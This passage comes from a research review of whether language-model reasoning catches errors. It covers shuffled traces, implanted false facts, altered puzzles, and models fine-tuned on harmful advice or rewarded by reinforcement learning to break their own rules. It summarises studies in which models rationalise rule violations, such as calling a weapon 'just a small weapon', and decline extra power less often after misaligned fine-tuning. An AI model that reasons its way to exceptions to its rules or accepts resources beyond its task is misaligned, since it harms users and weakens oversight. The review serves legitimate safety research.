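The models trained on swapped traces never wrote a valid trace, while those trained on correct traces often did, but not reliably. In a separate test of longer problems, only about half of the correct paths in the hardest group came with a valid trace. Reinforcement learning on the final path raised the accuracy of the model trained on cave-like mazes with correct traces from 56% to 89%, but the share of its correct paths with a valid trace fell from 81% to 43%. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) argue in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* that calling such text "thinking" is dangerous because it confuses people about what the models are and leads to questionable research.

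The maze results seem to contradict those of Li, Cao and colleagues, whose model got worse after training on steps from other problems. Whether the traces are consistently irrelevant may explain the difference. When Valmeekam and colleagues swapped only some of the traces, accuracy first fell, then recovered as the share of swapped traces approached 100%. A model can learn to work out the path from the maze alone if the trace is always irrelevant, but when only some traces are relevant, it can't distinguish them from the rest. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen model had also learned from ordinary text that each step builds on earlier ones, while the maze models started without having learned this.

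It is less clear why an irrelevant trace helps at all. Extra tokens allow extra computation, but Gandhi and colleagues' placeholder tokens gave no such benefit. Unlike placeholders, swapped traces still have the right format and contain general information about mazes.

Together, these experiments refute the idea that a model learns correct reasoning simply by copying correct steps. It may instead learn a sequence of moves such as try, check and try again, since removing or scrambling that sequence eliminated the gains in Countdown and mathematics. But higher accuracy after training on traces is not enough to show that a model has learned to correct itself. In the maze experiments, a model gained more than 70 percentage points from traces that could not have corrected anything in the maze at hand.

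### People and models on the same problems

Herd's case that models lack metacognitive skills rested partly on an early version of *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (Li, Kargupta and colleagues, 2025), which compares people with models. The current version defines 28 elements of reasoning, including logical consistency, choosing a strategy, checking a step and judging overall progress. GPT-4.1 marked these elements in about 192,000 traces from 18 models and in 1,346 recordings of people thinking aloud. The people worked on 30 problems that 15 of the models also attempted.

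Some of the problems were well-structured, with a clear goal and a known method, such as textbook word problems. Others were ill-structured, with unclear goals and several defensible answers. Both groups used a narrower range of elements on the ill-structured problems, with a drop of 41% for people and 26% for models. The larger sample does not support the contrast between models that narrow their approach and people who switch flexibly between strategies. The Decoder's *New study maps how AI models think* drew that contrast when summarising the earlier version, which had only 54 human recordings.

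It does show that people checked their steps and progress about as often on ill-structured problems as on well-structured ones, whereas models checked much less often on ill-structured problems. Li, Kargupta and colleagues suggest that training on checkable answers has taught models to check mainly where they can recompute an answer. That is plausible, but they did not test it by varying the training.

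Verification also took up a 71% smaller share of the reasoning in traces that led to wrong answers. Checking may have prevented errors, or the models may have checked less on problems they had misinterpreted. A reader would get little warning of the errors, because the models' wrong traces were almost as coherent as their right ones, while people's reasoning became noticeably less coherent when they went wrong.

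Successful traces also tended to begin by identifying the relevant features of the question, whereas models most often started deriving a solution immediately. In the goat puzzle, identifying these features first would show that there is no wolf. Similarly, in Li and Goyal's interruption tests, most models recovered better if they had already restated the question.

### When instructions help and when they harm

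Li, Kargupta and colleagues turned the typical order of successful traces into instructions for each type of problem. For a dilemma, the model was to identify the values in conflict, then list possible resolutions, then work out what follows from each. They tested 15 models on 50 problems of each of 11 types. Each model had originally solved half of its problems, so the test could reveal harm as well as help. Accuracy changed by the following numbers of percentage points:

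| Models | All problems | Well-structured | Ill-structured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five weakest | −3.6 | −2.7 | +0.8 |
| Five in the middle | +1.0 | +4.7 | +2.7 |
| Five strongest | +5.3 | +5.9 | +9.7 |

Individual results differed widely from the averages. The strongest models gained 18.8 points on dilemmas but lost 4 on logic puzzles. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model, one of the weakest, gained 21 points on ill-structured problems but lost 23 on well-structured ones. Li, Kargupta and colleagues think following a plan while solving a problem is itself demanding, so weaker models lose more from the disruption than they gain from the plan.

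The gains on dilemmas are hard to interpret because these questions have no answer key. The judge instead compared each response with one from Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had also written the instructions, so the guided responses may have improved or only become more like Claude's. The gain of 5.9 points on well-structured problems is more reliable evidence that strong models have useful strategies they don't apply unprompted.

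Detailed examples in a prompt can also mislead models. *From Harm to Help* (2025) found that when a worked example shares much of its wording with the new question, models often treat the two as equivalent and copy intermediate steps or even the conclusion. The example then causes the kind of false match that the strategy it teaches is meant to prevent.

### Choosing when to check

The instructions in that experiment depended on someone first identifying the type of problem. A model working alone has to choose which strategy to use and when. Many seem to check all the time instead. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (Zhao, Dai and Awasthi, 2025) used Gemini 2.0 Pro to classify the points at which DeepSeek-R1 backtracked on mathematics and logic problems. The great majority of these backtracks served no purpose, and reasoning models backtracked even when they were relatively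 confident in a solution.

Zhao, Dai and Awasthi interpret this as a general habit of caution. Training favours frequent backtracking because knowing exactly when to backtrack would require knowing where the errors are, which is the hard part. The habit can be useful. When they corrupted a solution as a model wrote it, for instance by inserting the word "not" at random, a small model distilled from R1 lost much less accuracy than an ordinary Qwen model of the same size. A needless check is also not a false alarm if the model keeps the right answer, and it uses only extra time and tokens.

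Untargeted checking works better for slips than for systematic errors. A slip can occur anywhere, so frequent checks will catch some. To correct a systematic error, the model has to recheck one particular assumption, and it may recheck many other details without reaching that one, as Yang and colleagues' models did after an unrelated opening.

In *InjectRBP*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2026) examined whether the best mixture of strategies depends on the type of problem. They divided traces into paragraphs and labelled each one as stating a goal, moving forward, summarising, exploring, verifying or concluding. From the traces for one set of problems, they calculated how often each kind of paragraph followed the previous two. They then made Qwen3-8B follow those frequencies on another set by inserting a suitable opening word, such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", at each step.

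On the 2025 AIME, the model normally scored 58.7%. It scored 63.3% with patterns from other mathematics problems, 57.8% with patterns from science questions and 56.7% with patterns from programming. Wu, Yu and colleagues conclude that reasoning must match the type of problem. The evidence for this is weak, because the normal score varied between runs with a standard deviation of 4.4 points, and because on an easier mathematics set, patterns from programming did better than those from science and almost as well as those from the AIME.

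A second method used past right and wrong answers to learn which kind of paragraph to favour next. It improved AIME scores by 2 to 9 points across four model sizes, but changed scores on the easier mathematics and programming problems by less than one point. Better timing of each kind of paragraph may therefore help on hard problems. However, the method labelled paragraphs by their opening words, and the experiments with shuffled traces show that a word like "Wait" can mean very little.

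### Tasks without an answer key

Sotala's proposed self-questions would be most useful for tasks such as fiction, which have no answer key. The drop in self-monitoring on ill-structured problems suggests that checking learned on mathematics does not automatically carry over to such tasks. Results from Li, Cao and colleagues hint at the same problem. After their model learned from 17,000 mathematics and programming traces, its mathematical reasoning was much better, but its score on an instruction-following test went from 78.7% to 77.8%. Following instructions is also what failed in Sotala's coaching example. QwQ, whose extensive reasoning training had made it stronger at mathematics, scored only 42.5% on the test. The test did not specifically target learned mistakes, so it gives only a rough idea of how well the reasoning habits carry over.

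Developers could instead train the habits directly on open-ended tasks, usually by asking people which of two answers they prefer. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi collected pairs of correct answers to 50 questions, one with backtracking and one without, and asked Gemini 2.0 Pro to choose between them as a human rater would. It chose the answer without backtracking in a substantial majority of cases. Training on such choices would discourage backtracking, even if backtracking prevented errors on other questions.

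This can happen even when every rater is honest and accurate. Suppose a direct answer is worth 1 on eight questions out of ten and 0 on the other two, where it is wrong. A careful answer is worth 0.9 on all ten because it is slightly tedious to read. Raters prefer the direct answer on eight of the ten questions, but its average value is 0.8, compared with 0.9 for the careful answer. If the model cannot tell in advance which questions are difficult, training on the comparisons alone may lead it to choose the worse style.

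Zhao, Dai and Awasthi prove a general version of this. They treat a model as choosing among *m* strategies learned in pre-training, and assume that there are far more possible questions than strategies. Any method that learns only from comparisons, even unlimited and perfectly accurate ones, then falls short of the best achievable result on some goal by a factor that grows at least as fast as √m. This is a worst case, and the gap may be smaller on real tasks. They also point to a remedy from voting theory, in which raters sometimes score how good an answer is as well as choosing the better of two. A number of scores proportional to (log m)² is enough to keep the result within a constant factor of the best achievable. Developers could also tell raters not to penalise backtracking, but they would need to know beforehand which habits are worth keeping.

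## Experiments with wrong patterns trained into the model

In the most direct tests of self-correction, researchers train a wrong pattern into a model's weights, where it can affect both the model's answer and its check of that answer. Some also show whether the right pattern is still in the model, which might then recover it by reasoning.

### False facts

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. Some were plausible, such as an invented news event from after the model's training data ended. Others were absurd, such as the claim that gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square. They compared three methods:

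- *Prompting* put the false fact in the model's standing instructions. Claude wrote 20 persuasive versions, and the researchers used the most effective.
- *Mechanistic editing* changed the weights that link a subject to a property, for example so that the best temperature for baking a cake became 450°F instead of 350°F.
- *Synthetic document fine-tuning* trained the model further on 40,000 generated news articles, textbook passages and other documents that treated the fact as true, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

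To test whether the model would use a fact as well as repeat it, the researchers gave it tasks that depended on the fact indirectly, such as programming a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. The model generally passed these tests when it had learned the fact through prompting or document training, but did poorly after mechanistic editing. The researchers then told the model that it had just learned something false and should reason from first principles. They also asked it to find the errors in a text containing the false claim, and had a second model argue against the claim for four turns. The model often abandoned beliefs that came from a prompt but mostly kept those from document training, except for some of the absurd ones.

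Longer reasoning made almost no difference. Slocum and colleagues implanted six false facts in Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, and lengthened its reasoning in four ways, such as asking for up to 30 steps or forcing it to write a set number of tokens. They always told it to think critically and look for contradictions. In one trace, Qwen acknowledged that 350°F was common baking advice but still settled on 450°F. It switched between the true and false claims in at most 10% of traces. These switches were usually to the truth when the implanted fact was absurd, but to the falsehood when it was plausible.

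The longest traces in this test had about 1,200 tokens, because beyond that Qwen only repeated itself. That is short for a reasoning model, so the result does not rule out an effect of much longer reasoning. Slocum and colleagues suspect that current training gives models no incentive to criticise their deeply held beliefs. The content of the documents may also matter, because it included reasons and consequences that fitted the false fact, so a model that checked the fact against what it had learned would find support for it. Across several families with 1 to 72 billion parameters, larger models believed the false facts at least as strongly as smaller ones.

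### Whether the truth is still in the model

The model that had learned the wrong law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but recognised it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. The model had therefore retained the right law but did not apply it. Self-correction should work best in this situation, but the model looked for the error only when asked to, not while solving ordinary problems.

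The researchers also trained 20 other false facts and 20 true ones into Llama 3.1 8B in the same way. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity, to separate true statements from false ones. The probe detected most of the false facts, but it missed all the invented events dated after the model's training data ended and three of the five dated before. Detection does not prove that the model disbelieves a fact, because the probe may have responded to the unusual style of the generated documents.

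Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, used a tool that translates activity in a model's middle layers into words. They counted how often words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared while Qwen3-8B processed a false claim. These words appeared often in the original model. In copies that had learned one false fact from documents, they still appeared for other false facts but not for the learned one. The training had apparently removed the signal only for that fact. However, the researchers calibrated the tool on the original model, so it may miss signals that the training altered.

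Such a model has little reason to doubt the fact while it reasons. Sutradhar and Roger left reasoning on when they tested belief. They also tried to train a single model to believe any fact placed in its prompt, but beliefs trained in one fact at a time held up best when a user said authoritative sources contradicted them.

A model may be able to recover the truth from related knowledge if training has not changed that knowledge too. *ThinkEval* (2025) tests whether a model can still deduce a fact that an edit has overwritten, for example by deducing the fictional school Hogwarts from Slytherin, one of its houses. Evidence in the conversation can help more directly. *CRANE* (2026) studies edited facts in models that reason about images. It reports that when an image contradicts an edited fact, as none did with the bakers' temperatures, the model's reasoning often uses the image to reject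 the fact, even though the edit is correctly stored.

### Familiar puzzles with a changed condition

Ordinary training already teaches models the well-known solutions to classic puzzles, so experimenters don't need to train them in. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, relied on this to measure the kind of mistake in the goat example. They wrote 80 variations on ten classic puzzles, each with a small change that makes the answer simple, and altered 84 competition mathematics problems so that they needed a different solution.

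In one variation of the Fibonacci rabbit problem, the starting pair is permanently infertile, so the correct answer is two rabbits. A reasoning model rejected this reading as trivial, treated the infertility as temporary and calculated the Fibonacci sequence. Another question included a statement that it was not a Tower of Hanoi problem. A model treated this as a typing error and solved the Tower of Hanoi.

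Four of the models could run with long reasoning switched on or off, which allows a comparison within one model. A judge also read the first 15 paragraphs of each response to see whether the model had understood the changed conditions. These are the results for the puzzles:

| Model | Right answers, long reasoning off | Right answers, long reasoning on | Understood the conditions, off | Understood the conditions, on |
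|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 67.7% | 37.2% | 84.2% | 96.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 64.5% | 38.0% | 86.2% | 97.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.9% | 65.6% | 94.1% | 94.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.3% | 52.8% | 89.3% | 79.7% |

With long reasoning on, the Qwen models almost always identified the changed condition but still got most of the puzzles wrong. The condition should have exposed the mistake, but the models gave reasons to disregard it. They also had a better pattern available, since they solved about two thirds of the puzzles with long reasoning off. All the models were instructed to reason step by step in both modes, so the comparison is between shorter and longer reasoning.

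The mistake usually developed gradually. Jang and colleagues compared each paragraph of a trace with the solutions to the original and altered problems. Accuracy changed little when up to about 40% of a trace's paragraphs resembled the original solution, but it fell sharply above that level. In reasoning models, such paragraphs tended to become more common as the trace went on.

Limiting Qwen3-32B's reasoning to 2,000 tokens raised its accuracy on altered AIME problems from 30% to 51%, but lowered its accuracy on the original problems from 73% to 29%. A better remedy was to tell the model that the question contained no errors and that it must follow the instructions as written. Three such hints raised accuracy on the altered problems to between 36% and 43%, and left accuracy on the original ones about the same. These gains are only a little larger than the margins of error, but they suggest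 that part of the problem is the model's tendency to assume that unusual questions contain errors.

That distrust is often reasonable. Real users make typing errors, and a question that nearly matches a famous puzzle may well be a careless copy of it. The puzzles also favour a model that takes a question literally and answers quickly. But long reasoning did not always do worse. QwQ solved 38% of the puzzles, while Qwen2.5-32B, the ordinary model it is built on, solved 30%. All the models date from early 2025 or before, so the scores do not describe current ones. The results still show that a model can notice the decisive fact and follow the familiar pattern anyway.

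### Games with hidden rules

A familiar pattern can also mislead a model that has to discover an unfamiliar one. *Evaluating the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) tested whether models could work out the rules of chess, poker, dice and blackjack games from short records of play. Some rules were the usual ones, and others were invented, such as one that lets a chess piece move any distance in a straight line and then one square diagonally.

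Most models identified more than 90% of the usual rules. Reasoning models did worse than ordinary ones on the invented rules in all four games. For one invented chess rule, ordinary models such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 were right 55% to 65% of the time, while their reasoning counterparts were right less than 25% of the time. In a poker example, five consecutive prime numbers beat three of a kind. GPT-4o suggested a pattern based on primes, while OpenAI's o3 reasoned for over two and a half minutes, concluded that the hand with more distinct cards wins, and filled in the rest with the standard rules of poker.

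To explain how errors enter, Jin and colleagues treat reasoning as a series of small questions, each of which moves the model's current guess. If *e* is the distance between the guess and the truth, then after step *k*

eₖ = (1 − γₖαₖ) · eₖ₋₁ + γₖεₖ

Here α measures how well the question is aimed at the problem, from −1 to 1, ε is random error in the answer, and γ is how far the answer moves the model's guess. With γ = 0.5, a well-aimed question with α = 0.8 reduces the error to 60% of its original size. A misleading question with α = −0.4 increases it to 120%, even if the model answers perfectly, as in a wrong line of thought in which every step is sound.

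On this account, a model can fail by asking the wrong question, answering it wrongly, or stopping at the wrong time. Jin and colleagues argue that there is a best length of reasoning, beyond which the expected error rises again. However, if α, γ and ε behave the same way on average throughout, the expected error under the formula moves steadily in one direction. For the error to fall and then rise, something must get worse along the way, such as the questions becoming less relevant.

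Jin and colleagues address each failure without retraining the models. They gave the models a fixed way of dividing up the task, starting with a list of the relevant objects, along with guidance on solving each part and a limit on total output, which was 1,000 tokens in the poker example. They report consistent improvements. In the poker example, o3 then reasoned for 59 seconds and concluded that a hand made up entirely of primes beats three of a kind, which is close to the true rule. The example combined the added structure with the output limit, so it does not show which of them helped.

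The comparison between reasoning and ordinary models has two weaknesses. It pairs DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, with a version of R1 that has only 32 billion. GPT-4o, one of the models tested, also judged whether each answer matched the true rule. The within-model comparisons from Jang and colleagues are better evidence that long reasoning itself can strengthen a wrong pattern.

### Harmful advice, with reasoning on and off

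Developers can also train a model to behave badly, and the bad behaviour may spread beyond the subject of the training. *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley et al.) fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user it was insecure. The model then gave malicious advice on unrelated matters and said that AI should enslave humans. If a model like this reasons before it answers, it might return to the behaviour it learned earlier, or it might make excuses for the new behaviour.

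*Thought Crime*, a 2025 study by Chua and colleagues, provides evidence that a model's reasoning can produce excuses for harmful answers. According to Kaplan's *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Chua and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on subtly harmful medical advice with reasoning switched off, then tested it with reasoning switched on. The model still gave harmful answers, often after reasoning that gave a harmless-sounding justification. But they did not test the same model with reasoning off, so the result does not show whether reasoning prevented other harmful answers.

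Kaplan made that comparison with a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B. Each fine-tuned copy learned from 6,000 medical questions and answers, and the share of harmful answers varied between copies. Kaplan then asked new medical questions, as well as unrelated ones that tested whether the model would decline resources or powers beyond what its task required. The table gives the change in how often it declined them, in percentage points, compared with a copy trained only on correct advice:

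| Harmful share of the training data | Declining extra power, reasoning off | Declining extra power, reasoning on | Harmful medical answers, reasoning off | Harmful medical answers, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | −4.7 | 0.0 | 8% | 0% |
| 50% | −15.0 | −0.9 | 25% | 0% |
| 75% | −30.4 | −1.2 | 42% | 2% |
| 90% | −36.1 | −8.7 | 51% | 4% |
| 100% | −42.9 | −12.1 | 54% | 7% |

This is the clearest case of reasoning overcoming a trained-in error. The weights are the same in both modes, yet most of the harmful behaviour disappears when the model reasons first. But the wrong pattern remained in the weights. The model's internal activity, measured with reasoning off, changed steadily with the share of harmful advice. When that share was 100%, some harmful answers persisted despite the reasoning, which agrees with the results of Chua and colleagues.

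Very little reasoning was enough to produce the effect. In the copy trained on 75% harmful advice, 256 tokens of reasoning reduced the drop in how often the model declined extra power from 21 points to 5, although the software usually cut the model off before it had finished. In a separate run, Kaplan replaced the reasoning with rows of dots or one repeated sentence. The drop was 23 points with no reasoning, 15 with either filler and 5 with the model's own reasoning. It is uncertain whether filler helps, because its difference from no reasoning was statistically clear in only one of four comparisons.

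Kaplan considers three explanations. First, the fine-tuning data contained no reasoning, so fine-tuning may have mainly changed how the model answers directly. Second, reasoning may let the original safety training influence the answer again. Third, reasoning improved every copy, which left less room for differences between them, but this could not hide a gap of 30 points. The filler result partly supports the first explanation, because dots cannot detect a mistake. Real reasoning helped more than filler, so its content also matters. The results do not establish that the model noticed a harmful impulse and rejected it, since it may never have had the impulse when reasoning.

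Reasoning before an answer can protect a model only if it happens. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a small model distilled from R1 that almost stopped reasoning after further training on ordinary instructions. At the end of the request, a probe could still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones as well as it could before that training, so the model had kept the relevant knowledge. Stronger reasoning also does not always help. *When Thinking Backfires* (2025) reports that models became more likely to comply with malicious requests after prompts or mathematics training had strengthened their reasoning. The paper links this to effort-saving reasoning patterns.

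### When rewards shape the reasoning as well

Kaplan's fine-tuning did not train the reasoning itself. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) let a model reason throughout training that rewarded it for breaking its own rules. They first taught OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b a set of rules that included avoiding harm. They then used reinforcement learning to reward it for answering harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems, and to penalise it for answering the same requests when they were stated plainly.

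The rules slowed the learning but did not stop it. After 60 steps of reinforcement learning, the model gave harmful answers to 60% of new requests in mathematical form, compared with 82% for a copy that had not learned the rules. After 120 steps, the two rates were about equal. In 92% of its harmful answers, the model with the rules first reasoned that they did not apply, for example because a homemade blade was "just a small weapon". The copy did this in 34% of its harmful answers and often treated the request as an ordinary calculation.

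The model kept referring to the rule, so it still had it, but it used its reasoning to find an exception. Reminding it of the rules, either in the instructions or at the start of the reasoning trace, still left harmful answers far above their earlier level. This is evidence against the idea that a model needs only a prompt to look for its fault. Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, found the same tendency outside safety. After reinforcement learning gave Llama 3 8B a preference for either risky or safe choices, the model increasingly twisted contrary instructions to justify that preference.

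Both studies reward the outcome and don't constrain the wording of the reasoning. The model has to reconcile its rules with an answer that breaks them, and it can do this with a plausible excuse. Both studies use fairly small models and rely on another model to judge which reasoning counts as an excuse.

### Practice in leaving unsafe reasoning

Reinforcement learning can also reward a model for abandoning such reasoning. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-ReSET*, trained three reasoning models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to recover from their own unsafe traces. Users can provoke such traces with *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. The method has four steps:

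1. The model reasons about a harmful or harmless request while a separate guard model labels each token as safe or unsafe.
2. If two tokens in a row are unsafe, software cuts the trace off at the first unsafe token and stores it.
3. The model later continues from the stored trace.
4. It earns a reward for a safe final answer to a harmful request. For a harmless request, the answer must also not be a refusal.

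The store has a fixed size and drops its oldest traces as new ones arrive, so the model practises on mistakes similar to those it currently makes. This avoids the mismatch between planted errors and a model's own errors, which caused models trained on planted errors to miss their own. Zhang and colleagues report that the trained models resisted jailbreaks better, especially unfamiliar ones, and were better at abandoning an unsafe line of reasoning than models trained with earlier methods. The trained models also kept their mathematical ability and did not start refusing harmless requests.

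During training, the guard detects and locates errors, and a second program judges the final answer. The model learns to recover with this help but must manage without it after training. This works for safety because one standard covers many different requests and models have usually learned how to refuse. The method would be harder to apply to a false belief about baking, because the guard would need to know the truth to recognise the error. Like other reinforcement learning, it also cannot teach the model to recover from a reasoning trace if the model never does so during training.

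Foerster, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) found in *Reasoning Introduces New Poisoning Attacks Yet Makes Them More Complicated* that models trained on reasoning traces poisoned with wrong patterns often recovered before giving their final answer.

### When reasoning exposes a trained-in error

The differences between these results may depend on what the training changed. Kaplan's fine-tuning taught the model to give bad answers directly, and the model largely avoided them when it reasoned. When training rewarded answers that followed reasoning, the model learned reasoning that led to bad conduct. The stubbornness on altered puzzles may also come from learned reasoning, because reasoning models practise long solutions to standard problems during training. Jang and colleagues did not establish which part of the training causes it, so this is a conjecture.

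False facts persisted even when the model reasoned, and this needs a separate explanation because the documents that implanted them contained no reasoning traces. Unlike a habit of answering badly, which competes with other ways of answering, a false fact can serve as a premise in any line of reasoning. The model uses it to evaluate other claims, and nothing in particular prompts it to check the fact itself.

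Reasoning is therefore most likely to expose an error when something the error hasn't affected contradicts it, such as an image, related knowledge that the training left intact, or a habit of careful answering from earlier training. The model must also give the contradiction more weight than the familiar pattern. The Qwen models had read the changed condition, and gpt-oss-20b had its rule available, but both reasoned their way to the error anyway. In these cases, more reasoning gives a model more opportunity to justify the error and does not raise the ceiling set by systematic errors.

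To test part of this directly, Kaplan proposes fine-tuning a model on the same harmful answers, but with reasoning included in the training examples. If reasoning then no longer reduced the harm, this would mean it had helped earlier largely because the original fine-tuning had not affected it. Most of the models in these experiments had between 7 and 70 billion parameters, and it is also unknown whether the benefit is as large in bigger models.

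## Observation of models reasoning freely and at work

When experimenters plant an error or train one into a model, they know what the model has to overcome, but the error is one they chose. Observing models without this interference shows which errors they make on their own and how often they revise their answers. It is much harder to tell from these observations whether the revisions helped.

### A million traces

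DeepSeek's report that its model had learned to reconsider its work made "aha moments" famous. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) examines how common and how useful such moments are, using more than a million traces from three small models during reinforcement learning. Most came from a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters, which worked on 500 competition mathematics problems (MATH-500), 130 cryptic crossword clues and 500 Rush Hour-style sliding-block puzzles, in which the player moves vehicles aside to let one car out. Copies of this model from 20 points in its training each answered every question eight times at each of four temperatures. The other two, a larger Qwen model and a Llama model, did only the mathematics.

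A trace counted as changing course if it contained a phrase such as "wait" and GPT-4o judged that the model had then materially revised its plan. This happened in 6.3% of traces and did not become more common during training. On a sample of 20 traces, GPT-4o agreed with the majority of human raters 90% of the time, but pairs of raters agreed only 70% of the time. The measure also misses silent recoveries, which were the usual kind in the distilled models that Phan and colleagues tested.

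The small Qwen model's traces were correct 2.6% of the time when they changed approach and 16.4% when they did not. This comparison is misleading because about five in six of the changes came from Rush Hour puzzles, which the model almost never solved whether or not it changed approach. Without Rush Hour, the rates were 15% and 28%.

### Why lower accuracy does not show harm

Even within mathematics, a hard problem makes a wrong answer more likely and also gives the model more reason to change course. Traces with a change would then be less accurate even if changing course had no effect at all. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro therefore also fitted a statistical model that gives each problem its own baseline, which in effect compares traces on the same problem. The last two columns show the gap in percentage points before and after this adjustment:

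| Model and task | Traces that changed course | Accuracy without a change | Accuracy with a change | Raw gap | Gap within problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, mathematics | 2.6% | 32.7% | 14.4% | −18.4 | −8.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, crosswords | 1.2% | 9.6% | 20.1% | +10.5 | +3.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 1.5% | 66.1% | 28.2% | −37.9 | −8.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | 5.0% | 45.7% | 28.2% | −17.6 | −5.3 |

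Problem difficulty thus explains more than half of each gap in mathematics. The remaining advantage in crosswords could be due to chance.

The remaining difference in mathematics still does not show that changing course did harm, because some attempts at the same problem go better than others even before any change. Suppose a model tries one problem ten times. Six attempts reach the right answer without a change of course. The other four go wrong, and the model changes course in three of them and rescues one. Attempts with a change are then right one time in three, and attempts without one are right six times in seven. Yet one change helped and the other two did no harm, so without them the model would have been right six times instead of seven. To remove this distortion, researchers would have to know how well each attempt was going just before the change.

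An experiment could avoid the problem. Whenever the model was about to write "wait", software could randomly either allow the word or make the model choose another continuation. The two groups would then differ only by chance, and any difference in accuracy would be an effect of the word and what followed it.

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro also looked for "aha" moments in a stricter sense. A problem qualified at some point in training if the model had almost always failed it before, had rarely changed course on it before, and now did better in traces with a change than in its traces overall. Hardly any problems qualified. But the last condition compares the same two unlike groups, so it could overlook changes that rescued a few failing attempts.

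The paper concludes that changes of course are symptoms of unstable inference and not a mechanism for self-correction. In these models, the changes were indeed too rare to contribute much to accuracy. However, the models were not strong reasoners. Training raised the small Qwen's mathematics score only from 31% to 35%, and the instructions capped each mathematics answer at 750 tokens, which leaves little room to start again. The instructions also affected the changes themselves, since for crosswords the model was instructed to write "Wait, we need to reconsider" whenever a check failed.

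DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o gave similar results on the same mathematics problems, but R1 was right only about half the time. Silver and colleagues had measured its accuracy at 92% on competition mathematics, so the set-up probably lowered its accuracy here. The paper also gives inconsistent figures for how often R1 changed course, with at most 0.25% in the main text and about 5% in the tables.

### Asking for a second look

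In another test, the models answered each mathematics problem and then answered it again with an added instruction to reconsider. The small Qwen's accuracy rose by 8.41 percentage points, from 32.2% to 40.6%. The paper's summary links this gain to uncertainty, but the figure covers all the answers, both certain and uncertain.

Because the paper counts the answers that changed in each direction, it is possible to work out the rates of repair and false alarm, and from them the accuracy above which such a review would do more harm than good:

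| Model | First answer | Second answer | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers spoiled | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 32.2% | 40.6% | 23% | 23% | 51% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 55.1% | 61.1% | 34% | 17% | 67% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.2% | 40.0% | 22% | 37% | 37% |

The small Qwen changed right answers to wrong ones at the same rate as it fixed wrong ones. It gained only because it started with twice as many wrong answers as right ones. Llama fixed wrong answers at nearly the same rate but changed far more right answers to wrong ones, and lost 4.2 points.

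Uncertainty did help to predict where a second look would pay off. The researchers measured it by entropy, which is low when the model gives nearly all the probability to one next token and high when it spreads the probability over many:

H = −Σ p · log p

The sum runs over all possible next tokens, and the researchers averaged H over the whole answer. In a smaller run with the fully trained 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen, they tried three wordings of the request. After they controlled for the problem and for whether the first answer was right, a one-standard-deviation increase in entropy multiplied the odds of a right second answer by 2.2 to 2.5. The larger Qwen showed no clear relationship, and in Llama higher entropy went with lower odds of a right second answer, so entropy is not yet a reliable way to tell when a model should recheck its answer.

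The model's own changes of course did not follow uncertainty in this way. In mathematics, they were less common in uncertain traces than in confident ones.

### Evidence and suspicion

A model can change course because it has found a contradiction, or because it has a doubt it can't yet justify. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty*, had GPT-5 pick out mathematics traces that went wrong, corrected themselves and ended with the right answer, and then say what had prompted each correction. Six ordinary models produced only 10 to 44 such traces each, and evidence of an error prompted nearly all of the corrections. Reasoning models produced hundreds:

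| Reasoning model | Successful corrections | Prompted by suspicion alone | Suspicions that were justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 731 | 35% | 37% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 680 | 31% | 24% |
| Qwen3-8B | 755 | 24% | 21% |
| Qwen3-14B | 622 | 22% | 16% |

The last column gives the share of suspicion-based corrections made when the model's reasoning was actually wrong. The average is 24.4%, so about three-quarters of these corrections questioned reasoning that was right. Many of these doubts probably did no harm beyond taking extra time. Larger models' doubts were not correct more often.

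This distinction matters for learned patterns. A dropped carry may lead to an impossible total, which is evidence of a mistake. The seven-crossing solution to the goat puzzle contradicts nothing in the trace, so a model that looks for errors only after a contradiction will give it as the answer. Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern in the ordinary models, whose failed attempts usually drifted away from the right answer without any visible error. They argue that in such cases a check that often raises false alarms is more useful than a precise one that never triggers. Their data make this plausible, but they did not test whether the model would have made the errors caught this way on every try.

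Researchers tested the value of doubt more directly by cutting off failed attempts at various points and adding a remark, such as "Wait, is that correct?", that did not say what was wrong. Two ordinary Qwen3 models then reached the right answer in about 15% of cases. Some of these attempts would have succeeded without the remark if the model had just resumed from the cut, but this was very rare when nine tenths of the attempt was already written, and the remark made the most difference at that point.

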